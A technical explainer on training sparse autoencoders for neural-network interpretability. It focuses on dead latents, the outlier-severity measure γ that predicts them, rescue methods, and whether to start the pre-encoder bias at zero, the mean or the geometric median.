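# Weight initialization and bias handling in sparse autoencoders

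## What a sparse autoencoder is and which parameters need a starting value

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network with a single hidden layer, trained on the activations of another, larger network, such as a language model. An activation is the vector that the larger network computes at one of its layers for one token (a word or piece of a word). The SAE rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long list, called the dictionary, that it learns during training. Researchers use SAEs to study the insides of neural networks because a single dictionary entry often represents something they can name, such as Arabic script or base64 code.

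An SAE's weights need starting values before training begins, and bad ones can leave most of the dictionary unused for the whole run. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) trained identically configured SAEs on a range of networks. Almost every dictionary entry came into use on the language model GPT-2, while 72% were never used on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures.

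### Why the dictionary is larger than the activation

Neurons, the individual entries of the activation vector, are poor units for interpreting a network because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated kinds of input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

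The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in activation space. A 512-dimensional space has at most 512 mutually perpendicular directions, so a network that represents several thousand features in it must let their directions overlap. Each active feature then interferes slightly with the measured values of others, which does little harm when only a few features are active at once.

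If this is right, a method needs more directions than neurons to separate the features. Bricken and colleagues therefore trained dictionaries of up to 131,072 directions on a 512-neuron layer, and did most of their analysis on one with 4,096. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained one with 16 million directions on GPT-4 activations.

When a dictionary has more directions than dimensions, there are infinitely many ways to write the same vector as a sum, and the vector alone doesn't determine which is right. SAE training favours sums that come close to the vector using few terms. Finding the sparsest sum exactly is NP-hard, as Bricken and colleagues point out, so an SAE instead uses one matrix multiplication and a cut-off. Sparsity also doesn't guarantee meaning. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide dictionary with one active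 direction per input could reconstruct everything perfectly and still reveal no structure.

### The equations

For an activation x of d numbers and a dictionary of n directions, the SAE computes

z = σ(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The n hidden units are called latents, and z holds their activations. The sparsity rule σ is applied to the vector of pre-activations, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x.

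| Parameter | Shape | Role |
|---|---|---|
| b_pre, the pre-encoder bias | d | Shifts the input before encoding |
| W_enc, the encoder weights | n × d | Row i is the direction that latent i reads |
| b_enc, the encoder bias | n | Raises or lowers each latent's pre-activation |
| W_dec, the decoder weights | d × n | Column i is the decoder direction of latent i, the vector it adds to the reconstruction when active |
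| b_dec, the decoder bias | d | A constant part of every reconstruction |

Many SAEs use one bias as both b_pre and b_dec, and some leave b_pre out. GPT-2 small's activations have 768 entries, so an SAE with 32,768 latents has about 25 million numbers in each of its two matrices and only 768 in b_pre. Those 768 have more influence than their number suggests because they enter the pre-activation of every latent.

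### Sparsity rules and how to score the result

The oldest of the common rules is ReLU, which replaces negative pre-activations by zero and leaves positive ones alone. ReLU by itself does not make z very sparse, so the training loss adds an L1 penalty, the sum of all activations times a coefficient λ:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The penalty reduces the number of active latents, but it also lowers their activation values, a side effect called shrinkage. Halving a latent's encoder row and encoder bias while doubling the length of its decoder direction halves that latent's penalty without changing the reconstruction. Bricken and colleagues prevent this by keeping every decoder direction at length one.

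Gao and colleagues prefer the TopK rule, which keeps the k largest pre-activations for each input and sets the rest to zero. The loss is then the squared error alone, so there is no λ to tune.

JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold θ. It sets pre-activations below θ to zero and leaves those above θ unchanged. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) train such SAEs with a penalty on the number of active latents, regardless of how large their activations are.

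That number is L0, the standard measure of sparsity. The standard measure of fidelity is normalized mean squared error, which is the SAE's average squared error divided by the error of always predicting the mean activation. It ranges from zero for perfect reconstruction to one for an SAE that does no better than the mean, and it can exceed one if the SAE does worse. Errors can be compared fairly only between SAEs with similar L0, because reconstruction gets easier as more latents are allowed to fire.

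### A forward pass by hand

In this example, the input is x = (7, 9) and the dictionary has three latents, with decoder directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), each of length one. The encoder rows are the same three vectors, b_pre and b_dec are both (1, 1), and the encoder bias starts at zero.

Subtracting b_pre leaves (6, 8). The pre-activations are 6, 8 and 0.6 × 6 + 0.8 × 8 = 10. Since (6, 8) lies along the third direction, the sparsest correct answer is z = (0, 0, 10).

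With ReLU alone, all three latents stay active. The first two together contribute (6, 8), the third also contributes (6, 8), and the decoder bias brings the total to (13, 17). L0 is 3 and the squared error is 36 + 64 = 100. TopK with k = 1 keeps only the third latent, whose activation is 10, and reconstructs (7, 9) exactly.

A ReLU SAE can also use its encoder bias to leave only one latent active. With b_enc at −9 for every latent, the pre-activations become −3, −1 and 1, so only the correct latent fires, but its activation is 1 instead of 10. The reconstruction is (1.6, 1.8) and the squared error is 81. JumpReLU with a threshold of 9 selects the same latent but keeps its activation at 10, so the reconstruction is exact. Rajamanoharan and colleagues argue for JumpReLU because it separates deciding whether a latent fires from estimating how strongly it fires.

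### Why a silent latent cannot repair itself

Write w_i for the encoder row of latent i, b_i for its encoder bias, d_i for its decoder direction, and e = x − x̂ for the error. Let s_i be the slope of the sparsity rule at latent i, which is 1 if the latent is active and 0 if it is not. The chain rule gives the gradients of the squared error:

∂L/∂w_i = −2 (d_i · e) s_i (x − b_pre)

∂L/∂b_i = −2 (d_i · e) s_i

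∂L/∂d_i = −2 z_i e

In the ReLU example with the bias at −9, the error is (5.4, 7.2). For the third latent, d_i · e = 9 and s_i = 1, so the gradient on its encoder row is −18 × (6, 8) = (−108, −144), and a step of gradient descent makes the latent fire more strongly. For the first latent, d_i · e = 5.4, so switching it on would also reduce the error. But its slope and activation are both zero, so all three of its gradients are zero.

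A zero gradient on one input is harmless if other inputs activate the latent. For example, the input (21, 1) would give the first latent a pre-activation of 11 and nonzero gradients. But a latent that no input in the data activates is dead, and it gets a zero gradient on every example. The L1 penalty does not help, because its gradient contains the same factor s_i. The latent's weights stop changing once the optimizer's remaining momentum runs out.

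A latent can die in two ways. Under any of the activation rules, its pre-activations can be too low on every input, and a large activation mean can cause this before training begins. Under TopK, a latent with positive pre-activations can also die if at least k other latents have higher pre-activations on every input.

A dead latent can recover only through changes to parameters other than its own. In experiments on synthetic data, Simon and colleagues found that outranked latents recovered mostly because the activations of live latents fell, which opened places in the top k. Latents with permanently negative pre-activations recovered only when the pre-encoder bias changed, and they never recovered when the researchers froze that bias.

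JumpReLU differs slightly because its threshold is trainable. Rajamanoharan and colleagues use an approximate derivative that gives the threshold a gradient only when the pre-activation is close to it, so a latent far below its threshold still gets no gradient. The January 2025 recipe in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), informal notes from the AI company's interpretability team, adds a small penalty on latents that do not fire. This penalty gives inactive latents a gradient, and the team found it extremely helpful against dead latents.

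### How long a silence counts as death

A latent counts as dead if it doesn't activate over a set number of tokens, but that number varies widely between papers. Gao and colleagues use 10 million tokens. Simon and colleagues use 100,000 held-out examples, and 256,000 examples during training. Bricken and colleagues waited 12,500 training steps, or about 102 million activation vectors at their batch size. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) sets the limit at 100 steps for GPT-2 and 1,000 for the larger Mistral.

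The percentages are therefore not directly comparable. A healthy latent that fires on each token independently with a one-in-a-million probability has about a 90% chance of staying silent over 100,000 examples, and so being counted as dead. Over 10 million examples, that chance is about 0.005%. Simon and colleagues found that their own dead counts level off by about 100,000 examples. However, their dictionaries mostly had 8,192 latents, and Gao and colleagues found that typical firing rates fall as dictionaries grow, so the same may not hold for dictionaries with millions of latents.

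A low dead count can also make an SAE look better than it is. Bricken and colleagues found a cluster of latents that fired about once in ten million tokens and almost never had a recognizable meaning, and they described some of these as effectively dead. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark on synthetic data, reports the opposite case, in which latents counted as dead within its measurement window still fired on rare occasions.

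### Rescue methods

AuxK, from Gao and colleagues, adds a second loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the live ones. The term uses the dead latents with the largest pre-activations, typically 512, and usually has a weight of 1/32. It increases compute by about 10%.

At set points in training, the resampling method of Bricken and colleagues gives each dead latent a new decoder direction, copied from an input that the SAE reconstructs badly. It points the new encoder row in the same direction, makes it a fifth of the average length of the live rows, and resets the encoder bias to zero, so the latent fires weakly and has little effect at first.

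The January issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) introduced ghost gradients, a method that runs a second forward pass through only the dead latents. This pass uses an exponential function instead of ReLU, so every dead latent has a positive output and a nonzero slope. An extra loss term scales the pass's output to half the length of the SAE's reconstruction error and compares it with that error, which tends to push the dead latents' pre-activations upward.

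Ghost gradients and resampling have a mixed record. By February 2024, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* was reporting that ghost gradients made little difference on larger models. Two months later, the team had dropped both methods because a revised training setup, which included new starting values, left fewer than 1% of latents dead (*Circuits Updates*, April 2024). The team had not tested each change separately, so it is unknown how much the new starting values contributed. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still relies on resampling.

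AuxK has worked better. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) uses a version of it and reports at most 3 dead latents out of 16,384 at its recorded checkpoints. But AuxK applies ReLU to the dead latents before decoding them, as Simon and colleagues observe. Starting values therefore matter most for latents whose pre-activations are always negative, because they get no gradient from AuxK either.

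### The values to choose

Before the first training step, someone has to settle the following, roughly in this order:

1. The bias centre, meaning the point that b_pre subtracts from every input. Zero, the mean of the activations and their geometric median are the usual candidates, and an SAE with a separate b_dec needs a value for that as well.
2. The decoder directions, one for each latent, which can be random or come from the data.
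3. The encoder weights, which can be an independent random draw or a copy of the decoder directions.
4. The norms, that is, how long the decoder directions and encoder rows are at the start. Together they fix the size of the first reconstructions.
5. The encoder bias, along with the thresholds in a JumpReLU SAE, which governs how often each latent fires on the first batches.

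## Measuring whether the activation mean will leave latents dead at the start

The share of dead latents can vary almost as much within one network as it does between GPT-2, which has hardly any, and AlphaFold3, which has 72%. In ESM3, a protein language model, Simon and colleagues found more than 80% of latents dead in early layers and fewer than 20% in later ones. Since the SAE was the same throughout, the activations had to be causing the difference.

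The researchers' first guess was that unusually large activations corrupt the gradients, so that training slowly breaks the encoder. What they found was more direct: most of the latents were dead before the first gradient step. On AlphaFold3 the figure at that point was 99%, and the 72% describes the SAE after training. The deciding quantity is the size of the activation mean relative to the variation around it. Simon and colleagues call it outlier severity:

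γ = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖

Here μ is the mean activation vector and σ is the vector of per-dimension standard deviations. Both come from a sample of activations, so γ is available before SAE training.

### A constant shift and a varying signal

Suppose that all biases start at zero and that each encoder row is a random vector of length one. The pre-activation of latent i is then w_i · x, which splits into two parts:

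w_i · x = w_i · μ + w_i · (x − μ)

The first part, the shift, is the same for every input. The second part, the signal, depends on the input and averages to zero.

Simon and colleagues illustrate the split with activations in which one dimension is always near 1,000, while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. Each encoder row has length one, so a latent's signal also has a standard deviation of only about 1. If the row has +0.01 in the large dimension, the latent's shift is +10 and it fires on every input. If that entry is −0.01, the shift is −10 and the latent never fires. Only latents whose entry is almost exactly zero still respond to the input's content.

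An entry of 0.01 is also smaller than typical. In 768 dimensions, the entries of a random unit vector are typically about 1/√768, or 0.036, in magnitude, so the typical shift is about 36 in either direction.

OSU NLP Group's *Debugging Bird-MAE Activations* describes a case close to this toy one in Bird-MAE, an audio network for bird sounds. About 80% of the latents in TopK SAEs were dead from the start of training. One of the 1,024 activation dimensions always lay between about 2,550 and 4,625, while the others mostly stayed within ±10. The large value first appears in the output of the network's first MLP (the feed-forward part of a transformer layer) and persists through all later layers. It does little harm to Bird-MAE itself, because later layers normalize their input first and have learned a weight near zero for that dimension. An SAE that reads the raw activations receives the large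 value directly. The group solved the problem by recording activations after the normalization.

### How many latents never exceed zero

Most activations are less extreme than those in the toy case, where the outcome is obvious. Simon and colleagues derive the share of dead latents for any γ in four steps. In their derivation, Φ(a) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a.

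Each latent's shift is the dot product of μ with a random unit vector, which can be drawn by dividing a vector g of d independent standard normal numbers by its length. The product g · μ is exactly normal with mean zero and variance ‖μ‖², and the length of g is close to √d when d is large. The shifts are therefore approximately normal across latents, with mean zero and standard deviation ‖μ‖/√d.

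By the same argument, a latent's signal has a standard deviation of about σ_r = ‖σ‖/√d across inputs, because the squared distance between an input and the mean averages ‖σ‖². This approximation requires many dimensions that are not strongly correlated. The shifts therefore have a standard deviation across latents that is γ times the standard deviation of one latent's signal across inputs.

Now take a latent with a negative shift −t. It exceeds zero on an input only if its signal there is greater than t. Over N inputs, the expected number of such successes is N(1 − Φ(t/σ_r)). Simon and colleagues draw the line between dead and alive where this number equals one, which gives

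t = C σ_r, with C = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N)

For N = 100,000, C is 4.26. This cutoff is a convention, since a latent with one expected success still has roughly a 37% chance of getting none. But C changes slowly, from 3.72 for 10,000 inputs to 4.75 for a million, so the exact choice matters little. The formula also assumes independent samples, which neighbouring tokens in a text are not, but this has little effect for the same reason.

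The last step is to ask how many latents have a shift below −C σ_r. Dividing that limit by the standard deviation of the shifts gives −C/γ, so

P(never exceeds zero) = Φ(−C/γ)

The number of dimensions cancels out, so γ is comparable between AlphaFold3, with 384 dimensions, and the genomic model Evo1, with 4,096. The formula also depends on μ only through its length, so one dimension with a mean of 1,000 is as harmful as ten dimensions with a mean of 316 each.

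As γ approaches zero, so does the predicted death rate. As γ grows, the rate approaches 50%, because whether a latent ever activates comes to depend only on the sign of the shift, and both signs are equally likely. By symmetry, the share of latents that are positive on every input equals the share that are dead. In the toy case with 768 dimensions, γ is about 36, so about 45% of latents are never positive, another 45% always are, and under a tenth switch on and off with the input.

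### How many latents never enter the top k

A TopK SAE sets a higher bar, because a latent must also rank among the k largest pre-activations out of n on at least one input. When γ is large, the signals are too small to reorder latents whose shifts differ widely, so roughly the same k latents win on every input. The bar is then the shift that only k of the n latents exceed:

τ_k = t_k ‖μ‖/√d, with t_k = Φ⁻¹(1 − k/n)

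A latent dies if its shift lies more than C σ_r below this bar. Dividing by the standard deviation of the shifts, as before, gives

P(never enters the top k) ≈ Φ(t_k − C/γ)

Setting t_k to zero recovers the first formula. As γ grows, the death rate approaches 1 − k/n, because only the k latents best aligned with the mean survive.

For n = 8,192 and k = 64, t_k is 2.42. With N = 100,000, the two formulas give:

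| γ | Never exceed zero | Never enter the top k |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8% | 84% |
| 5 | 20% | 94% |
| 15 | 39% | 98% |
| Limit for large γ | 50% | 99.2% |

The last column includes the latents in the middle column. Gao and colleagues found that the k largest pre-activations are almost always positive, so a latent that never exceeds zero has practically no chance of entering the top k. Some measured results separate latents that never exceed zero from those that do but never enter the top k. For Evo1, Simon and colleagues count 17% of latents in the first group and 79% in the second.

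A longer observation window barely helps. Over the 10 million tokens that Gao and colleagues use, C rises to 5.2, and the predicted rates at γ = 5 fall only to 15% and 92%. A wider dictionary doesn't help much either. At γ = 5 and k = 64, the formula predicts about 480 live latents out of 8,192 and about 950 out of 131,072, so a dictionary sixteen times as wide has only about twice as many latents that can fire.

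The TopK formula is tight only when γ is above about 3, because its threshold accounts only for how the mean shifts the pre-activations. On any single input, the signals also spread the pre-activations, so the true threshold is close to t_k √(‖μ‖² + ‖σ‖²)/√d. This is higher than the formula's threshold by 2% at γ = 5, 5% at γ = 3 and 41% at γ = 1. At γ = 1, the formula predicts 3% dead latents, while the corrected threshold gives 20%.

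### Why each token needs normalizing first

Computing γ from raw activations can give a misleadingly low value. If the biases are zero, multiplying an activation by a positive number scales all its pre-activations equally, without changing their signs or order. Differences in activation length between tokens therefore don't affect which latents are dead at the start, but they do affect the raw γ.

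Suppose that all tokens point in nearly the same direction, half with length 1 and half with length 19. The mean has length 10 and the standard deviation along that direction is 9, so the raw γ is only about 1.1, even though any latent that points clearly away from the shared direction is dead on every token. Scaling the tokens to the same length removes almost all the variation, so γ becomes very large, which correctly reflects the dead latents.

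Simon and colleagues therefore apply LayerNorm to each token before measuring γ. LayerNorm subtracts the average of the token's entries and divides by their standard deviation. They use the normalized activations only for the measurement and train the SAE on the originals.

The correction is largest for vision transformers. In one of them, DINOv3-7B, normalization raises γ by a median factor of 5.3, and by 16.9 in the most extreme layer. Without normalization, this model's layers with higher γ tend to have fewer dead latents (rank correlation −0.61), because the layers with the worst offsets also have the most uneven token lengths. The median factor is 2.5 on GPT-2 and 1.1 on ESM3, whose tokens already have similar lengths.

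### Which outliers raise γ

Large activations are common in transformers, but many of them leave γ low. The ones that matter here are dimension-level outliers, dimensions whose value is large and nearly constant across all inputs. Much of the literature on outliers instead concerns token-level outliers, which are extreme values on particular tokens.

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a clear case of the token-level kind. In LLaMA2-7B, at most four of the roughly 40,000 values in a hidden state are massive. The largest is about 2,600, against a median of 0.2. These massive values occur only on the first token and the first full stop or line break, and in GPT-2 they occur only on the first token. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) also finds such values in a few fixed dimensions, on starting tokens and tokens with little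 meaning.

These spikes are harmless in this respect because they leave a dimension's mean small relative to its standard deviation. If a dimension has the value v on a share p of tokens and zero on the rest, its mean is pv and its standard deviation is v√(p(1 − p)), so their ratio is √(p/(1 − p)), whatever the size of v. A spike on one token in 4,096 gives a ratio of about 0.016. The ratio exceeds 1 only when the dimension has the value v on more than half of all tokens, and it reaches 15 at about 99.6%.

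A high mean in one dimension is therefore a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that latents will start dead, because that dimension may also vary a lot. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, studied "rogue dimensions", which lie far from zero and also have unusually high variance. In the last layer of the language model XLNet, one dimension averages 180, while the others average about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. If the large dimension were constant, γ would be about 8. *Assessing the Impact of Anisotropy in Neural Representations of Speech* (2025) found a similar pattern in the speech model wav2vec2. In every layer except the input layer, the highest dimension mean is several orders of magnitude larger than the next highest, so γ is worth measuring before training an SAE on wav2vec2.

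Timkey and van Schijndel also report the average cosine similarity c between random pairs of tokens, from which γ can be estimated. For tokens of length one, ‖μ‖² equals c and ‖σ‖² equals 1 − c, so

γ = √(c/(1 − c))

For layer 6 of GPT-2, c is 0.485 and γ is 0.97, in line with the value below 1 that Simon and colleagues give for this model. For the last layer of XLNet, c is 0.884 and γ is 2.8, well short of 8, so the rogue dimension must vary considerably. One layer earlier, c is 0.981 and γ is 7.2, and at that value the TopK formula predicts about 97% dead latents. Simon and colleagues did not test XLNet. They were able to fit SAEs with no dead latents after training to every language model they did test, but this may not be possible for all language models.

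Phi-2, another language model, looks safe by this measure. In *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction*, Tuomi (2026) found that the length of Phi-2's mean activation is 33% to 44% of the average activation length, excluding the first 16 positions of each document. If activation lengths are similar across tokens, γ is about 0.35 to 0.5.

But the same split into shift and signal applies to the hidden units in Phi-2's own MLPs. Their weights point away from the mean, which keeps the median unit inactive on more than 92% of positions. When Tuomi removed the mean direction from the input to one layer, strong activations became about nine times as frequent. So a small mean can keep a unit inactive if training has aligned the unit's weights against it. The formulas for γ apply to random encoder rows, which have no such alignment.

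### Tests on synthetic and real activations

Simon and colleagues first tested the formulas on artificial data, where they could control γ. Each 50-dimensional sample was the sum of five directions, picked at random from 100, plus a constant in one dimension. They raised γ from about 1 to 50 by increasing the constant. Death rates always rose with γ, and the share of latents that never exceeded zero closely matched Φ(−C/γ).

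Two further sweeps varied the dictionary size from 10 to 100 times the input dimension and k from 5 to 100. The researchers changed γ in one sweep by changing the mean, and in the other by changing the spread while holding the mean fixed. Latent death followed the same curves in both, which is good evidence that it depends on the ratio of the mean and spread rather than on either alone.

The researchers used real activations from 454 layers of 19 language, vision, protein and genomic models, with 10 million tokens from each. The Spearman correlation, which equals 1 when two rankings agree perfectly, was 0.82 between γ and the share of latents that never exceed zero, and 0.89 between γ and the share that never enter the top k. These correlations involved no fitting to the data, and the relationship also holds within families of models.

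The sample is less varied than 454 layers from separate networks would be, since layers of one network resemble each other. Only 87 of the layers come from language models, and nearly half come from models run on protein data. A rank correlation also measures only whether γ puts layers in the right order, not how close the predicted rates are to the actual ones. A few individual cases roughly show how close they are.

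AlphaFold3 has a γ of about 15, for which the TopK formula gives a dead-latent rate of 98% at the start of training, and the measured rate was 99%. Layer 24 of ESM3 has a γ of about 8, for which the formula gives 97%, while Simon and colleagues report 83% for ESM3. They measured 33% on layer 11 of GPT-2. Timkey and van Schijndel's cosine similarity for that layer implies a γ of about 1.3, for which the formula gives 22%. This is too low, as expected at such a small γ. The latents that start dead on GPT-2 revive during training, which happens much more easily when γ is low.

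Some of the scatter comes from a factor that γ does not measure. When activations vary in only a few directions, as on Evo1, many latents stay dead even after the mean is removed.

### Why heavy tails make the formula overpredict

The ESM3 result is off in the opposite direction from GPT-2's, probably because of the assumption that signals are normally distributed. With normal signals, the largest of 100,000 values lies about 4.3 standard deviations above the mean. Real signals sometimes have heavier tails, so extreme values are more common, and a single extreme input is enough to keep a latent from being dead.

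Simon and colleagues checked this by projecting ESM3 activations onto 5,000 random directions. On layer 29, the median of the largest signals was 8.0 standard deviations. A latent with a shift of −6 standard deviations would therefore be dead under the formula but fires on a few inputs in that layer. Replacing 4.26 with 8 in the formula at γ = 10 lowers the predicted share of latents that never exceed zero from 33% to 21%. This 12-point drop is similar in size to the errors they observed in the affected layers of ESM3 and the related ESM2-650M, where the measured share was 5 to 15 percentage points below the curve for γ between about 5 and 15.

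Excess kurtosis, which is zero for a normal distribution and increases as the tails get heavier, can be used to predict where the formula will be less accurate. Simon and colleagues found that the kurtosis of the individual activation dimensions predicts the kurtosis of the random projections with a correlation of 0.97, so there is no need to sample projections. The formula is accurate to within 1% where kurtosis is near zero, and it remains a close approximation up to about 0.3, which covers most of the layers they studied. In the middle layers of ESM3, kurtosis reaches about 1.4, and Φ(−C/γ) is better treated as an upper bound on the share of latents that never exceed zero.

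## Choosing the starting value of the pre-encoder bias: zero, mean or geometric median

When γ is high, a random encoder row picks up a large constant shift from the activation mean, and the pre-encoder bias can remove it. If b_pre starts at a vector c and the encoder bias at zero, the first pre-activation of latent i is

w_i · (x − c) = w_i · (μ − c) + w_i · (x − μ)

The shift depends on the distance between c and the mean μ. It disappears if c = μ and stays at full size if c = 0. The third common choice for c is the geometric median, which is close to the mean in most data but changes little when a few tokens are extreme.

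### What published recipes use

Bricken and colleagues added a pre-encoder bias after finding that, on toy data with a constant offset, training worked as expected only with a learned bias at both the input and the output. They started it at the geometric median of the dataset, not at the activation mean as Simon and colleagues describe. Gao and colleagues did the same with a sample of the data. So did Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2024) in *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*, whose method splits the dictionary among several small SAEs and sends each input to one of them.

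Several other recipes start at zero. Anthropic's April 2024 setup has no pre-encoder bias, and its encoder and decoder biases both start at zero. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 language models, subtracts a bias before encoding during training but starts it at zero. Stevens's training guide also recommends zero for the decoder bias. Anthropic's January 2025 recipe starts the decoder bias at zero but uses data to set each latent's encoder bias so that the latent fires at a target rate, which indirectly compensates for the mean.

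Other researchers subtract the mean from the data before training. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does this for the activations of an image model. O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, normalized text embeddings to zero mean and unit variance and had no dead latents at the end of training. But they also used an auxiliary loss for dead latents, so centering may not be the only reason.

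Subtracting the mean from the data gives the same initial pre-activations as starting b_pre at the mean, but b_pre can still change during training. Centering the data also requires adding the mean back to the reconstructions before inserting them into the original network.

### A token's own average is a different quantity

Gao and colleagues also subtract a mean from each activation before it reaches the SAE, but they average over the entries of that one activation. This mean is a single number that differs from token to token, whereas the dataset mean is a vector of d numbers that is the same for every token. The two subtractions have very different effects on a constant offset.

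Suppose a dataset has two token activations, (100, 1, −1, 0) and (100, −1, 0, 1). Each activation's own average is 25, and subtracting it gives (75, −24, −26, −25) and (75, −26, −25, −24), which still point in nearly the same direction. Subtracting the dataset mean, (100, 0, −0.5, 0.5), instead gives (0, 1, −0.5, −0.5) and (0, −1, 0.5, 0.5), which contain only the variation between tokens.

Subtracting the average of a token's activation across its dimensions removes only the part that lies along (1, 1, …, 1). If the offset lies in just one of d dimensions, this multiplies its length by √(1 − 1/d), a reduction of less than 0.1% for 768 dimensions. Gao and colleagues then scale each token's activation to length one, which doesn't remove the offset either, but the starting value of b_pre in their setup does.

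### The geometric median and Weiszfeld's algorithm

The mean of a set of points x_i is the point m that minimizes the sum of squared distances, Σ‖x_i − m‖². The geometric median minimizes the sum of distances, Σ‖x_i − m‖. In one dimension, the geometric median is the ordinary median.

Setting the derivatives to zero shows why extreme points affect the two so differently. The mean satisfies Σ(x_i − m) = 0, so a point a thousand times as far away counts a thousand times as much. The geometric median satisfies

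Σ (x_i − m)/‖x_i − m‖ = 0

At the geometric median, the unit vectors pointing toward the data points sum to zero (as long as the median does not coincide with a data point). Because each vector has length one, only a point's direction from the median matters, not its distance. Fewer than half of the points can take arbitrary values without moving the estimate arbitrarily far.

This equation has no closed-form solution in general, but solving it for the m in the numerator gives a weighted average with weights 1/‖x_i − m‖. Weiszfeld's algorithm computes that average repeatedly:

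1. Start from an estimate m, such as the mean.
2. Compute the distance from m to every point.
3. Give each point a weight of one divided by its distance.
4. Replace m by the weighted average of the points.
5. Repeat from step 2 until m barely moves.

If m lands exactly on a data point, step 3 divides by zero, so implementations usually put a small lower limit on the distances.

For example, take the points (0, 1), (0, −1), (−1, 0) and (99, 0). The first three are close to the origin and the fourth is extreme. Their mean is (24.5, 0), which is far from all four. The fourth point is 74.5 from the mean and the others are about 25 from it, so the fourth point's share of the total weight drops from a quarter to a tenth, and the first coordinate of the next estimate is 9.61. The second coordinate stays at zero throughout.

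| Step | First coordinate of m | Sum of distances |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the mean) | 24.5 | 149.0 |
| 1 | 9.61 | 119.3 |
| 2 | 3.24 | 106.8 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 102.8 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 102.1 |
| 5 | 0.07 | 102.0 |
| 6 | 0.02 | 102.0 |

The estimates converge to (0, 0), which is the geometric median. The sum of the distances to two points is smallest on the segment between them, and (0, 0) lies on both the segment from (0, 1) to (0, −1) and the segment from (−1, 0) to (99, 0). It therefore minimizes the total distance to all four points. Moving the extreme point to (9,999, 0) would shift the mean to (2,499.5, 0) but leave the geometric median unchanged.

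Simon and colleagues run the algorithm on only 500 tokens, which should be enough because the bias doesn't have to be exact. The mean of 500 independent samples typically differs from the true mean by ‖σ‖/√500, equivalent to a γ of about 0.045, which is far too small to leave any latents dead. The geometric median should be similarly precise on well-behaved data. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, so drawing the sample from many texts is sensible.

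### Whether training repairs a zero start

The starting value of the bias can matter, even though a bias that starts at zero can still learn the mean. Simon and colleagues tested this by training TopK SAEs with 100 latents, k = 5 and one shared bias on their synthetic data, for up to 2 million steps of 4,096 samples. At low γ, the dead latents recovered within a few hundred thousand steps, but at γ of 30 or more, 75% to 90% were still dead at the end.

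Much of this difference comes from how far the bias has moved toward the mean. If it has covered a share s of the distance, the remaining offset is (1 − s)μ, as if γ had fallen to (1 − s)γ. Latents that start out permanently negative get no gradient, so their encoder rows keep their initial random values, and the formula Φ(−C/γ) should still apply to them with the reduced γ. The last two columns below come from that formula, with C = 4.26.

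| γ | Distance covered by the bias | Never positive at the start | Still never positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | about 99% after 200,000 steps | 20% | 0% |
| 20 | about 90% after 2 million steps | 42% | 2% |
| 30 | 50–70% after 2 million steps | 44% | 32–39% |

The formula doesn't cover latents that die during training, which is one reason the measured totals are so much higher when γ is 30 or more.

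In the frozen-bias experiment at γ = 20, outranked latents revived within about 200,000 steps, whether or not the bias was trainable. Permanently negative latents depend on the bias to recover and took much longer. Even with a trainable bias, their number was still falling after 2 million steps.

Latents that point along the mean fire on every input early in training, and they quickly learn to reconstruct the mean. Their decoder directions have length one, so this requires large activations. Once they reproduce the whole mean, their activations start to fall. This lets outranked latents into the top k, but it also kills some live latents by pushing their pre-activations below zero. The pre-encoder bias makes this worse as it approaches the mean, because it lowers the pre-activation of every latent that points along the mean.

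Simon and colleagues call this collateral death. It was negligible at γ = 8. At γ = 20, one latent became permanently negative for every two that stopped being outranked. From γ = 30 the two numbers were about equal, so the total hardly changed, although many individual latents did. The same happened on layer 37 of the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5, where the outranked share fell by 79 percentage points and the permanently negative share rose by 76.

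### Why the bias learns slowly

One cause is that encoder weights multiply the input, while the pre-encoder bias b_pre is only subtracted from it. If one input dimension is always near 1,000 and b_pre starts at zero, raising that dimension's encoder weight by 0.01 adds about 10 to the latent's pre-activation, but raising b_pre by 0.01 removes only 0.01 of the offset. The gradients are similarly imbalanced because the gradient on an encoder row contains the factor x − b_pre.

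Simon and colleagues measured this by holding γ at 20 while varying the length of the mean from 10 to 200. At the start of training, the ratio of the encoder weight gradient to the encoder bias gradient grew in proportion to that length. They also tried SignSGD, which changes every parameter by the same amount at each step, but the latents still captured the mean within a few thousand steps. In a million steps, the bias covered about 60% of the distance when the mean had length 10, and barely moved when the mean had length 200.

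The other cause is competition from the latents. At first, every input has a large error in the direction of the mean, which gives the bias a strong and consistent gradient. But within about 100,000 steps, the latents learn to reconstruct the mean, which removes most of that error. When the researchers froze all the weights, so that only the bias could reduce the error, the bias reached 99% of the mean in about 120,000 steps. In normal training at the same γ, it had reached only 87% after a million steps.

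The length of the mean therefore matters separately from γ. AlphaFold3 and layer 9 of ESM3 both have a γ of about 15 and start with about 98% of latents dead. But AlphaFold3's mean has a length of about 80,000, against about 500 for the ESM3 layer. After equal training, the dead share was still 98% on AlphaFold3 and had fallen to 83% on ESM3. (The 72% that Simon and colleagues report for AlphaFold3 elsewhere probably comes from a run with a different learning rate or length.)

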